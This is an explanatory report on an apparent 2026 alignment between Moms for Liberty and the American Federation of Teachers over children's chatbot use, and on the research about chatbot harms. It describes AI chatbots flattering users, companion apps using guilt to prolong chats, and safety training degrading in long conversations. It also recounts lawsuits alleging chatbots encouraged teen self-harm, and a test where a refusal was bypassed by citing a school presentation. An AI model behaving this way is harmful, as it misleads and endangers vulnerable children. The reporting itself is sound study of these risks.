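# Moms for Liberty and the American Federation of Teachers on Children's Access to AI Chatbots

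## Who are Moms for Liberty and the American Federation of Teachers, and which chatbots are at issue?

Moms for Liberty is a conservative parents' organization in the United States that campaigns for what it calls parental rights in schools. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is a national labor union for teachers, other school staff and several other professions. The two have been opponents since Moms for Liberty began in 2021. In March 2026, however, the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said that they were "together" on the risks that chatbots pose to children. *Conservative group, teacher’s union team up on chatbots* (Jones, 2026), the Semafor article that reported her remark, described the alliance as a meeting of "the unlikeliest of groups", which fits their history. The chatbots at issue are programs that answer in conversation and run on large language models, AI systems that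 learn from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it.

### Moms for Liberty

Three Florida Republicans founded Moms for Liberty. Tina Descovich and Tiffany Justice were former school board members, from Brevard County and Indian River County respectively, and Bridget Ziegler was on the Sarasota County school board. The founding is usually dated to January 1, 2021, but the Miami Herald reports that the group was founded in December 2020 and incorporated on New Year's Day. Descovich is now chief executive. The group is based in Melbourne, Florida, and is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" nonprofit, so it can lobby and do some election campaigning without having to publish its donors' names.

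Most of what is known about the size of Moms for Liberty comes from the group itself. It claims more than 300 chapters, according to the Associated Press' *Moms for Liberty Wanted School Board Seats* (2026), and more than 130,000 volunteer members, according to its website. The Associated Press also names the Heritage Foundation and the conservative donor Richard Uihlein among its funders. Chapters are local branches that pick their own causes and vote on which school board candidates to endorse.

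The group first opposed mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic, but soon took up other causes. In *Moms for Liberty*, a critical study from a research center on extremism, Cooter, O'Luanaigh and colleagues (2025) found that activists were opposing a Florida county's guidelines on LGBTQ students as early as March 2021. A Tennessee chapter formed the following month to fight "critical race theory", an academic theory about racism and law whose name activists applied to many kinds of lessons on race. The group then campaigned against library books and later turned to state legislation. In 2022 it backed the Florida law that critics call "Don't Say Gay", which restricts teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity.

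In those years the group worked mainly through school board elections. School boards govern local districts, and turnout is low, so a few committed voters can decide a seat. In *How did school board candidates endorsed by Moms for Liberty perform*, Perera, Valant and colleagues (2024) counted 340 endorsed candidates in 2022, of whom 47 percent won, and 166 in 2023, of whom 33 percent won. The group reported a better result for 2023, 90 wins out of 202, but the researchers found only 166 names on its website and got no answer when they asked about the rest. They also warn that a win rate cannot show whether an endorsement helped or hurt. In 2023 the group endorsed more candidates in liberal counties than in conservative ones, and only 22 percent of those in liberal counties won.

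The decline is clearest in Florida. The Florida Trib's *In home state, Moms for Liberty shows lackluster influence* (2026) draws on state campaign finance records. In 2022 the group's Florida committee gave $13,500 to 54 school board candidates, and 32 of them won. In 2024 it gave a little over $2,000 to eight candidates, three of whom won, and by July 2026 it had given nothing to any. The donations were small, about $250 a candidate in 2022, so the endorsement probably mattered more than the money. Several chapters have also dissolved, including the one in Indian River County, which asked its school board in 2021 to remove 51 books from libraries.

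The group had once celebrated a "parental rights majority" on five large Florida school boards. Suncoast Searchlight's *Once a powerhouse, Moms for Liberty* (2026), published in September, forecast that the group would keep its majority on two of them, in Clay and Brevard counties. Hernández's *Voters reject Southern Nevada school board candidates backed by Moms for Liberty* (2026) reported that in November, both candidates the group supported for the Clark County school board, which covers Las Vegas, lost to Democratic incumbents. Two candidates with a similar platform had won there in 2024.

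Descovich rejects the idea that the movement is fading, and points out that its mission was never limited to school boards. She has a point. While local support shrank, the group gained a regular hearing in the Trump White House, and by 2026 it had less influence in many school districts but more in Washington. It is also still active in the districts. Moms for Liberty's *School Boards Put On Notice* (2026) describes M4L AWARE, a program announced in October 2026 that uses AI to monitor school board agendas in more than 13,000 districts and alert members before a vote. Since the group uses AI itself, its complaint is about what AI does with children and who gave permission, not about AI as such.

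### The American Federation of Teachers

The AFT is much older and larger. Teachers founded it in Chicago in 1916, and it belongs to the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. It has 1.8 million members, according to its press release *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. They include schoolteachers, classroom aides and other support staff, college faculty, government employees, nurses and early childhood educators. Weingarten, a lawyer and former social studies teacher, has been president since 2008.

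The union is openly political and tied to the Democratic Party. Weingarten is a Democrat, and the AFT's *Americans voted for pathways to a better life* (2026) includes a photograph of her in Texas that October at a campaign event with Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who went on to win the governorship. Descovich, an opponent of the union, told a conservative outlet that 99 percent of teachers' unions' political donations go to Democrats. Nobody seriously disputes that Democrats are the party that benefits.

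The AFT is separate from the National Education Association (NEA), the larger of the two national teachers unions, though news reports may refer to both as "the teachers unions." The NEA draws its members mainly from education, is not part of the AFL-CIO, and holds a charter from Congress, a form of federal recognition that the AFT lacks. In July 2026, Republicans introduced a bill to revoke that charter. Both national unions consist of state and local affiliates, which negotiate contracts, lobby state legislatures, and can take their own positions. A few state unions belong to both, including New York State United Teachers, which has nearly 700,000 members.

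Education Week's *Welcome to the ‘Funky’ Politics of the Tech in Schools Debate* (2026) reports that a state teachers' union in Iowa supported a bill on classroom screen time from Samantha Fett, a Republican legislator and founding member of a local Moms for Liberty chapter. The union is an affiliate of the NEA, so its support for the bill does not commit the AFT, and it is evidence about only one state union and one Moms for Liberty chapter.

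### The quarrel before 2026

The disagreement between the two groups began with school closures. In July 2020, as districts were deciding whether to reopen, the AFT's leadership resolved to support local strikes, as a last resort, where reopening plans did not protect the health of staff and students. The union saw this as a matter of workplace safety, but such pressure was Moms for Liberty's original grievance. In a statement to Florida Bulldog (2023), Descovich and Justice traced the group's beginnings to the time when "teachers' unions locked students out of schools". Governors, state agencies and school districts held the formal power to close schools, so the accusation is about the unions' influence over them.

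The argument over lessons and books was more personal, because it concerned what individual teachers did in class. In November 2021, the New Hampshire chapter of Moms for Liberty offered $500 to the first person who caught a public school teacher breaking a new state law on teaching about race and discrimination. The AFT's New Hampshire affiliate challenged the law in court the following month, and in May 2024 a federal judge ruled it unconstitutionally vague.

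NBC News' *Conservative parents and teachers unions become unlikely allies fighting tech in schools* reports that Moms for Liberty also called the unions an "education mafia" that parents "cannot trust", and called educators who offered children books on LGBTQ themes "groomers", a word for adults who prepare children for sexual abuse. Suncoast Searchlight notes that nobody substantiated the claims about teachers and school librarians corrupting children in Florida. After the November 2023 elections, in an interview that O'Neil reported in *Moms for Liberty Co-Founder Has a Message for Teacher's Union Boss* (2023), Justice set out a strategy for a "David and Goliath" struggle against the unions, in which she saw the group as the weaker side.

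The AFT accuses conservative activists of using cultural disputes to weaken public education and move public money to private schools. In its column on the November 2026 midterms, it said voters had rejected "the far-right's culture wars and privatization agenda". Other opponents in Florida have said that Moms for Liberty wants to destroy public schools. The group's founders deny this and say they want parents to have a part in their children's public schooling. The two sides therefore disagree partly about motive, which is one reason agreement on a particular policy does so little to settle the dispute.

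The hostility continued after the March 2026 alliance. Descovich told NBC News that the national unions were still "despicable", but offered to stand with state unions that defended parental rights. In August, she blamed the AFT and the NEA for the failure of American public education and called their political spending a "money laundering scheme for political corruption", as Rodriguez reported in *Teachers Unions Have Become the Democratic Party’s ‘Money Laundering Scheme’* (2026).

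### The chatbots a child may meet

Chatbots differ a good deal in purpose and in who controls them, even when the underlying model is much the same. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, will respond on almost any subject. The model processes the conversation so far, along with company instructions that the user does not see, and generates a reply piece by piece. A child can use the same chatbot for algebra, medical advice or companionship late at night, and no adult has to approve the subject beforehand.

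Companies set a minimum age for general chatbots in their terms of service. It is often 13, because federal law requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under that age. Users can easily type in a false birth date, so there is interest in age verification, which means checking a user's age with a document, a face scan or another method before giving access. Parents decide what happens on the devices and accounts they control. A school can block a chatbot on its own network and laptops, but not on a phone at home.

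A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, simulates friendship, romance or emotional support. Some bills call it an "AI companion". The company gives the model a name and a personality, and often a memory of earlier conversations, so that talking to it feels like a continuing relationship. Here too, the company and the parent usually control access, and companies can change the rules abruptly. Character.AI, for example, closed open-ended chat to users under 18 in November 2025. The boundary between companion and general chatbots is not firm. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT every evening is using it as a companion, so a law based on how chatbots are used would cover conduct that a law limited to products designed for companionship will miss.

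Children get access to AI tutors through school. One example is Khanmigo, from the nonprofit Khan Academy. The developer instructs the model to stick to schoolwork and give hints instead of finished answers, and teachers can review what students write. AI tutors are a form of student-facing AI, meaning AI that students themselves use at school, as opposed to AI that teachers use to plan lessons or draft letters. They are also part of ed tech, the broader category of teaching devices and software that includes ordinary school laptops and tablets. Much of the dispute between parents and schools is about ed tech in general, and parents who object to laptops do not necessarily object to chatbots.

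The school or district normally decides whether to use a tutor of this kind. It signs the contract, and under federal guidance it may consent to data collection on parents' behalf if the tool serves only an educational purpose. A parent may hear of the tool only after the child has started using it. Under an opt-in rule, a child could use a tool only after a parent had agreed in writing. An opt-out rule lets the child use it unless the parent objects, which favors whatever the school has already chosen. Tech Policy Press' *In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches ‘Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On’ Plan* describes parents trying to withdraw their children from ed tech, and some suing the companies behind the learning programs i-Ready and IXL over the use of children's data without parental consent. Districts can also set limits themselves, as the Los Angeles school board did when it voted unanimously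 to ban district-issued devices for the youngest students and to cap screen time by grade.

States can override all of these decisions because they may regulate both the companies and the schools. The Iowa bill, for instance, would limit digital instruction in elementary schools to 60 minutes a day, regardless of what a district or teacher preferred. Congress can in turn preempt the states by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

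## What was announced in March 2026?

Neither group announced an agreement in March 2026. At an event in Washington on March 19, Weingarten said that the two groups were on the same side. Semafor reported this the next day, and Moms for Liberty put a copy of the article on its website. A few days earlier, NBC News had reported that Moms for Liberty was joining former adversaries, including teachers unions, in a campaign against ed tech. The case for a March 2026 alliance depends on these two reports, but NBC's was about the technology that schools give to children, while Semafor's was about access to chatbots, which children can easily find without a school's help.

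### Descovich's offer to state unions

NBC called conservative parents and teachers unions "unlikely allies" in its headline. The Week's *How might the tech backlash change American education?* repeated the phrase as evidence that the reaction against school technology "cuts across partisan lines". Both outlets were describing a broad movement of parents and unions, not an arrangement between two organizations.

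Descovich's remarks to NBC were much more guarded than the headline. She called the national unions "despicable", and her offer to stand with state unions, read literally, excludes the AFT itself but could include its state affiliates. She spoke before Weingarten did, so she was not responding to Weingarten's claim and could have changed her mind afterwards. No statement from her about working with the AFT on chatbots has surfaced.

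### Weingarten's remarks

Weingarten spoke at Semafor's State of Happiness event, a two-hour morning program held with the polling company Gallup to discuss the 2026 World Happiness Report. The report looked at social media use and the wellbeing of young people. Semafor's *Inside the 2026 World Happiness Rankings* (2026) listed speakers including Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, the former surgeon general Vivek Murthy, and staff from Snap, Pinterest and Roblox. Nobody from Moms for Liberty was on the list, so the group had no one on stage to confirm or correct Weingarten's description of the relationship.

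Jones quoted Weingarten as saying that the two groups "haven't gotten along on almost anything." "We're together on this because we're seeing what is happening to our kids," Weingarten said. She added that it "really is us against" the money.

The word "chatbots" and the name Moms for Liberty come from Jones and do not appear in these quotations. There is little reason to doubt that Jones identified the group correctly, but it is less clear what Weingarten meant by "this". At an event about social media and young people, she could have meant chatbots or children's technology in general, and the broader meaning would fit better with what NBC had reported. A recording would settle the question, but no recording or transcript has surfaced. Semafor had planned to stream the event live, but at the end of April the page for the stream, Semafor's *The State of Happiness in 2026* (2026), still had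 only a note to check back for highlights.

It is also unclear whose money Weingarten had in mind. She most likely meant the technology industry's. In a speech that May, *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, Weingarten (2026) suggested a link between the Trump administration's hands-off approach to technology and the "tech titans" who were paying for the president's ballroom, library and political committees. But the division between "us" and the money was less clear than she made it sound, because the AFT takes money from technology companies too. It runs the National Academy for AI Instruction (the Academy), a teacher-training center that AI companies fund. According to a photo caption in Education Week, the Academy held its first training session on March 18, the day before Weingarten spoke, at the headquarters of the AFT's New York City affiliate.

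### Semafor's wording

Jones's article has four paragraphs, and the last two cover a standoff in Congress over online safety. According to Cammack, House members want insight into companies' algorithms, while the Senate wants control over how companies build them. Cammack expected "a tremendous amount of work" before the two chambers could begin to settle their differences. The White House published its framework for federal AI legislation the same day as the article, but Jones did not connect Moms for Liberty or the American Federation of Teachers to the framework or to any bill.

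Jones wrote in the text that Moms for Liberty "has aligned with" the union, but in the headline that the two "team up". Two groups can be aligned without ever having spoken, if they take the same position on an issue, whereas teaming up requires some joint work. Weingarten's remarks support "aligned", but nothing in the article supports "team up". Jones mentioned no meeting, document or plan, and quoted nobody from Moms for Liberty.

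Semafor labeled the article an exclusive and stated the alignment as fact, so Jones may have known more than the article contains. NBC had also already reported that Moms for Liberty was willing to work with some unions, which makes the claim more plausible. But Semafor may have used the label only because Weingarten was speaking at its own event. No later report with more details has surfaced.

### The response from Moms for Liberty

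Moms for Liberty's only known response to the article was to repost it on its website without comment, even keeping Jones's description of the group as trying to get race and LGBTQ themes out of schools. The group evidently knew what Weingarten had said and was content for its supporters to read it. This is some evidence that the group agreed with her, since it could have denied the claim or ignored the article if it thought the claim was false or embarrassing. The evidence is not strong, because organizations often repost news coverage of themselves.

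Moms for Liberty set out its position on AI in February, before Weingarten spoke, when it launched a campaign called the Safety in AI Education Initiative. In the group's announcement, Descovich said the aim was that "parents, not bureaucrats, corporations, or algorithms, hold the keys to the AI toolbox". Weingarten would probably agree about corporations but be less likely to accept the criticism of bureaucrats, given the group's long quarrel with school officials and unions.

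In the week after the Semafor article, the first lady, Melania Trump, hosted an international summit on children and technology. Descovich attended a session at the State Department with representatives of 45 countries. In Moms for Liberty's *Putting Children First in the Age of AI*, she praised the first lady for urging leaders to put children above politics. She also quoted at length from a speech by Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who warned against replacing parents with government. Descovich did not mention chatbots or the AFT in the post, although it was about protecting children from AI and appeared days after Semafor reported the alliance.

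At a White House event that month, the first lady imagined a robot teacher called Plato that would be "always patient, always available", Education Week reported. In an AFT statement, Weingarten said that the first lady had "said the quiet part out loud" and that the administration did not understand what teachers do.

Descovich and Weingarten held similar views on robot teachers, though. One of the principles in Descovich's post is that AI must remain a tool and must not replace teachers. Weingarten also acknowledged that the technology might be helpful as a tool, and insisted that nothing could substitute for a teacher. They disagreed about whether the first lady supported or opposed that principle. If their organizations had been coordinating their messages, this would have been an obvious occasion to agree.

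### How formal was the alliance?

The March 2026 alliance was a common position that Weingarten stated in public and Moms for Liberty did not dispute. Advocacy groups in a formal alliance usually do more. They might issue a joint statement, support the same bill, share money or staff, or appoint a joint spokesperson. None of these has surfaced. Weingarten and Descovich may have spoken privately, and Moms for Liberty would have some reason to keep that quiet, given what it tells its members about unions, but a coalition normally has to make itself known to lawmakers in order to influence them.

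Moms for Liberty and the AFT almost certainly did not back a shared federal bill that spring. In an interview published on April 6, Descovich told the Associated Press that her group was not yet lobbying for any specific federal legislation. "That will come next year," she said. She described AI in the classroom as a matter of parental control over education, and the article does not mention the AFT. At the state level, the closest to a shared bill was the Iowa screen-time bill, but the union that supported it belongs to the NEA.

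There is no report of either group giving the other money or lending it staff, and they had no common spokesperson. Weingarten said "we" on March 19, but that does not mean Moms for Liberty had authorized her to speak for it.

The AFT had joined a formal coalition with conservatives only two weeks earlier. On March 4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles for keeping AI under human control. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, described its supporters as a mixture of faith groups, conservative media figures, labor unions and progressive organizations. The AFT and Weingarten herself both signed the declaration. Other signatories include the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn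 Beck.

The declaration covers much of what Weingarten and Moms for Liberty supposedly agreed on. It would forbid companies to exploit children through AI interactions that create emotional attachment, and require them to test chatbots before release for harms such as an increase in suicidal thoughts. Signing was easy, and the individual signatories include a seventh grader, but neither Moms for Liberty nor Descovich was on the list as of May 12.

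That does not prove that they refused. Perhaps nobody asked them, and they might not share some of the declaration's other demands, such as a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. But the declaration is an example of a public commitment made across party lines that month, with a text and signatories that anyone can check. The alliance with Moms for Liberty has no such text.

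The AFT has also been careful to say what its other partners have and have not agreed to. In her May speech, Weingarten said that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted the outline of a safety and privacy standard for AI in schools, but warned that "it's not done until it's done". She also proposed a tax on large technology companies. Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology, AI restrictions* (2026) reports that a union spokesman later said Microsoft and OpenAI had not agreed to the tax, because the union had not asked them about it. In September, after months of negotiation, the AFT (2026) announced a standard with Microsoft that it described as legally enforceable. No similar clarification about Moms for Liberty has surfaced, probably because the two organizations had not agreed on any terms.

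Weingarten's May speech was her fullest statement of what she wanted done about children and AI, and it included a total ban on companion chatbots until at least age 16. She said she hoped both Democrats and Republicans would adopt the plan. A well-known conservative ally would have been very useful for that, but she did not name Moms for Liberty. She credited unnamed "parent groups" for working with the AFT on an earlier report about social media. Neither the union's press release, AFT's *Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On*, nor Chalkbeat's article about the speech mentions Moms for Liberty.

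Two groups could also reach the same position on this issue without coordinating, because most voters already hold it. In a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, published on the declaration's website, 73 percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI. The organizers had an interest in the result, and few people would say they opposed protecting children from manipulation. Even so, when an opinion is this common, the fact that two organizations share it is weak evidence that they are working together.

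Descovich's later comments make a closer relationship seem even less likely. In the August interview that Rodriguez reported, she accused the teachers unions of "trying to divide children from their families" and called for federal oversight of them. She made no exception for the AFT's work on AI.

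## What is known about the harm chatbots do to children?

Weingarten stood with Moms for Liberty because of "what is happening to our kids". Children's use of chatbots is easy to measure, but its effects on them are much harder to establish. American children start using chatbots early, often before they reach the minimum age, and a substantial minority turn to them when upset. Lawsuits and product tests give good reason to think that chatbots can respond to a child in dangerous ways, but nobody knows how often a child ends up worse off, and most of the careful experiments were done on adults.

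### How many children use chatbots

The best figures for younger children come from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for online safety. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which Common Sense published in October, 36 percent of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as had 55 percent of 11-year-olds and 73 percent of 13-year-olds. If the sample was spread evenly, it had only about 135 children of each age, so each figure could be off by about eight points, but the rise with age is too steep to be explained by sampling error.

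Common Sense counted any use of "an AI chatbot or companion", so a 10-year-old who once asked ChatGPT about dinosaurs counts the same as one who talks to a simulated friend every night. Regular use was less common. About a quarter of children aged 9 to 12 and nearly half of teenagers used AI at least weekly. Children who had used it the day before spent about an hour on it, whatever their age.

Only 11 percent of teenage AI users and 15 percent of younger ones said they enjoyed it "a lot". The gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other screen medium in the survey. When Common Sense asked children to name the one platform they could not live without, 4 percent chose ChatGPT, while 66 percent of the younger group and 32 percent of teenagers chose YouTube. Most children probably treat a chatbot as a tool, and any strong attachment is likely concentrated in a small group.

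A second survey produced much higher numbers. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 90 percent of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, and that nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. But The Jed Foundation, the suicide-prevention charity that ran the survey, collected its data in 21 schools and districts enrolled in its own programs, so the students are not a random sample of the country. The foundation also defined emotional use broadly, including uses much milder than a simulated romance, such as turning to a chatbot when stressed. One 15-year-old told NPR about repeatedly asking ChatGPT whether a chemistry test would ruin his grades.

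In November 2025 RAND, a policy research organization, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought advice or help from a chatbot when "feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed". RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2 percent had, up from 13.1 percent a year earlier. Almost the same share, 19.8 percent, had received counseling from a professional. Chatbot use was more common among those aged 18 to 21 than among younger teenagers, so the rate for schoolchildren alone is lower than 19.2 percent.

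The largest recent study is an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82 percent used AI to look up information, 68 percent asked it for advice and 33 percent used it as a companion. Gault also writes that 33 percent "had an AI companion", which sounds like a lasting relationship with a dedicated product, but using AI as a companion could mean much less.

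Neither version gives a rate for American children. Many of the respondents were adults, and use varied widely between countries. Almost 40 percent of young Brazilians used AI daily, compared with 20 percent in the United States, Canada and Britain. Gallup's page introducing the study, *Boston Children's Hospital*, also has Pinterest's name in its title but no explanation of what the company contributed.

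### How a chatbot could harm a child

The simplest way a chatbot can harm a child is by agreeing with them too readily. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that take their side, so a model trained this way can learn to flatter. If a child writes that all her friends hate her, a reply that agrees and sympathizes may feel better than one that questions whether it's true, but it may leave her more isolated.

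There is good evidence that chatbots flatter users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the flattering model as better and trusted it more. The participants were adults and the conversations were short, but teenagers are probably no less susceptible. RAND's researchers found that 92 percent of young people who sought advice from chatbots called it helpful, but cautioned that the figure may owe more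 to flattery than to good advice.

A chatbot's memory of past conversations could make the effect stronger, because a low mood or grievance that a child described last month can influence today's answer. This is plausible, but researchers have rarely tested memory separately from a chatbot's other features, and the evidence for it comes mainly from families' claims in lawsuits.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that more than a third of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt, a hint of something the user would miss, or a refusal to accept that the user was leaving. In follow-up experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.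 People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance more than enjoyment. The experiments show that the tactic keeps adults messaging after a brief chat, but they did not measure distress or dependence, or test how it affects children over several months.

Companion apps simulate affection as part of the product. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) notes that Character.AI's chatbots describe facial expressions and gestures in their replies. The worry is that children will come to prefer a partner that is always available and requires nothing in return, and will get less practice with people. There is little evidence that this happens to children, but some young people are clearly heavily involved with chatbots. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 in which the research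 company Surgo Health classed 9 percent of young AI users as "emotionally entangled superusers". These users were more likely to have been bullied, to feel put down by their parents or to have experienced violence at home.

Safeguards can also weaken during a long conversation. After hundreds of messages, a model trained to refer suicidal users to a crisis line may fail to do so, because the accumulated text may influence its reply more than the training does. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in August 2025, when it wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange goes on. This is unusually strong evidence because the company was describing a flaw in its own product. The problem is a particular concern for lonely children, who are the most likely to have very long conversations.

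Chatbots can give harmful replies even in short conversations. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, set up ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It then sent its 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for developers and judged 53 percent of the 1,200 replies harmful. The group wrote the prompts to look for failures, so the figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary use produces harmful replies, and the developer interface may lack protections that the consumer app has. OpenAI has since replaced the model. The test still showed that a user could get past a refusal simply by saying the information was for a school presentation.

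Sexual content is the harm that parents' groups mention most readily, and the best evidence for it is a company's own rules. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. The guidelines show that Meta had considered whether to allow such conversations and wrongly decided to, but not how many children had them.

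These risks are greater when no adult knows about the conversations. In RAND's survey, 63 percent of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. A friend who hears something alarming might tell a parent, but a chatbot conversation will usually stay private unless the company has built a system to alert someone.

### The lawsuits

The lawsuits describe several of these mechanisms affecting the same child, in much more detail than any survey does. But they are allegations by grieving or angry families, and in the available accounts, no jury has decided any of the three best-known cases.

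The first case was Megan Garcia's. Her son Sewell Setzer III, who lived in Florida, died by suicide at 14 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In October 2024, Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders in a deal with the company. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts the deal at $2.7 billion. Garcia alleged that the chatbots had drawn Sewell into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the company had released a product it knew was unsafe for children.

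In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment, which would have given the company a strong defense. Her ruling mattered for later cases, but she made no finding on whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes the allegations are true. In early 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle, so the case did not go to a trial that might have answered that question.

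In the Texas case, the family of an autistic 17-year-old identified in court papers as J.F. sued Character.AI in December 2024. His parents alleged that he became withdrawn and violent after he began using the app. They also alleged that one chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and that another, when he complained about limits on his screen time, expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. A second family in the lawsuit alleged that their daughter had encountered sexual content on the app from the age of nine. The company argued that the dispute belonged in private arbitration.

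CNN reports that Character.AI agreed to settle five cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, including Garcia's. J.F.'s was very probably among them. The terms are not public. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, so the settlements are weak evidence about what Character.AI's chatbots did.

By then Character.AI had already limited minors to creating one-time stories and videos. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". That counts the lawsuits among the causes but doesn't show how much they contributed. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses pending lawsuits against a company, so families who have not settled may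 have to wait and compete with other creditors.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents alleged that it became his closest confidant, that it discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt, and that it gave him information that helped him take his own life. They blamed design choices, including the memory feature and the model's agreeable manner, and said that OpenAI had rushed the model to market.

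OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. However, a chatbot could recommend a crisis line 100 times and still produce a dangerous reply later, a kind of failure OpenAI had acknowledged in August. The company introduced parental controls the month after the lawsuit was filed. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since OpenAI's denial.

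If Adam's parents are right, the danger is not confined to companion apps.

### Correlation and cause

Surveys consistently find that young people who use chatbots for emotional support are doing worse than those who do not. In the Jed Foundation's survey, students who used AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. In Gallup's survey, respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

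Neither finding shows that chatbots caused the harm, because children who are already lonely or suicidal have more reason to turn to a chatbot for company or help. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that the data could not separate the two explanations, and Gallup's researchers gave the same warning about loneliness.

Some evidence fits the idea that distress comes before chatbot use. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), the journal article behind RAND's figures, found that young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had almost twice the odds of seeking advice from a chatbot, after adjusting for other differences between respondents. These young people had a problem that they or their parents already recognized, and many were using the chatbot alongside medical care. Others turn to chatbots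 because care is out of reach. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that those who used AI during mental health struggles faced more obstacles to professional help, including cost and a lack of support from their caregivers. They often felt better immediately after using it, but the relief did not reliably last.

The influence could also run both ways. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health seek out AI, which may then aggravate their problems. If she is right, the children most drawn to chatbots are also the most likely to be hurt by them, and an average across all children would not show this.

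The most relevant recent experiment is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups should come from the longer abstention rather than from the kind of person who uses AI a lot.

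People who abstained from AI for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group. The estimated effect was small (β = −0.10), and a difference at least this large would arise about three times in 100 if abstaining made no difference (p = 0.03). The effect remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). The abstainers also met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Participants wrote about asking other people for help with things they would otherwise have given to AI.

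The result is striking because about 84 percent of these people said they used chatbots most often for productivity, not company. The likely explanation is that chatbots remove the need to ask a colleague or friend for help, which is a form of social contact. A student who asks ChatGPT about a math problem has one less reason to call a classmate, so even harmless homework help might lead to less social contact.

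But Zhao and colleagues did not aim to study children, who see classmates every day whether or not they need help. Participants also knew which group they were in, so anyone who expected a break from AI to be good for them may have answered accordingly. The p-values are only moderately strong. The experiment is good evidence that AI can slightly increase loneliness among people who use it regularly, but it does not estimate the risk to a child in crisis.

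Other experiments have found benefits. In a six-week study by Cachia and colleagues (2025), a wellbeing app built on generative AI improved American college students' resilience and sense of social connection, but had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Chan and colleagues (2026) asked 134 university students either to discuss their social dilemmas with an AI companion or to write in a journal every day for two weeks. The students with companions became more confident in social situations. Both teams tested tools intended to support wellbeing, on young adults, for a short time. A commercial app that earns more when users stay longer could have the opposite effect. These results suggest that simulated support can help some people, but they are weak evidence about how the apps available to children will affect them.

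### Whether chatbots help children learn

Teachers and parents also worry that children will stop thinking for themselves. There is more experimental evidence on this than on mental health, though less than the volume of research suggests. The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review published in November, is the broadest recent survey of that evidence. Walker, Fesler and colleagues started with 1,686 papers, of which only 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence.

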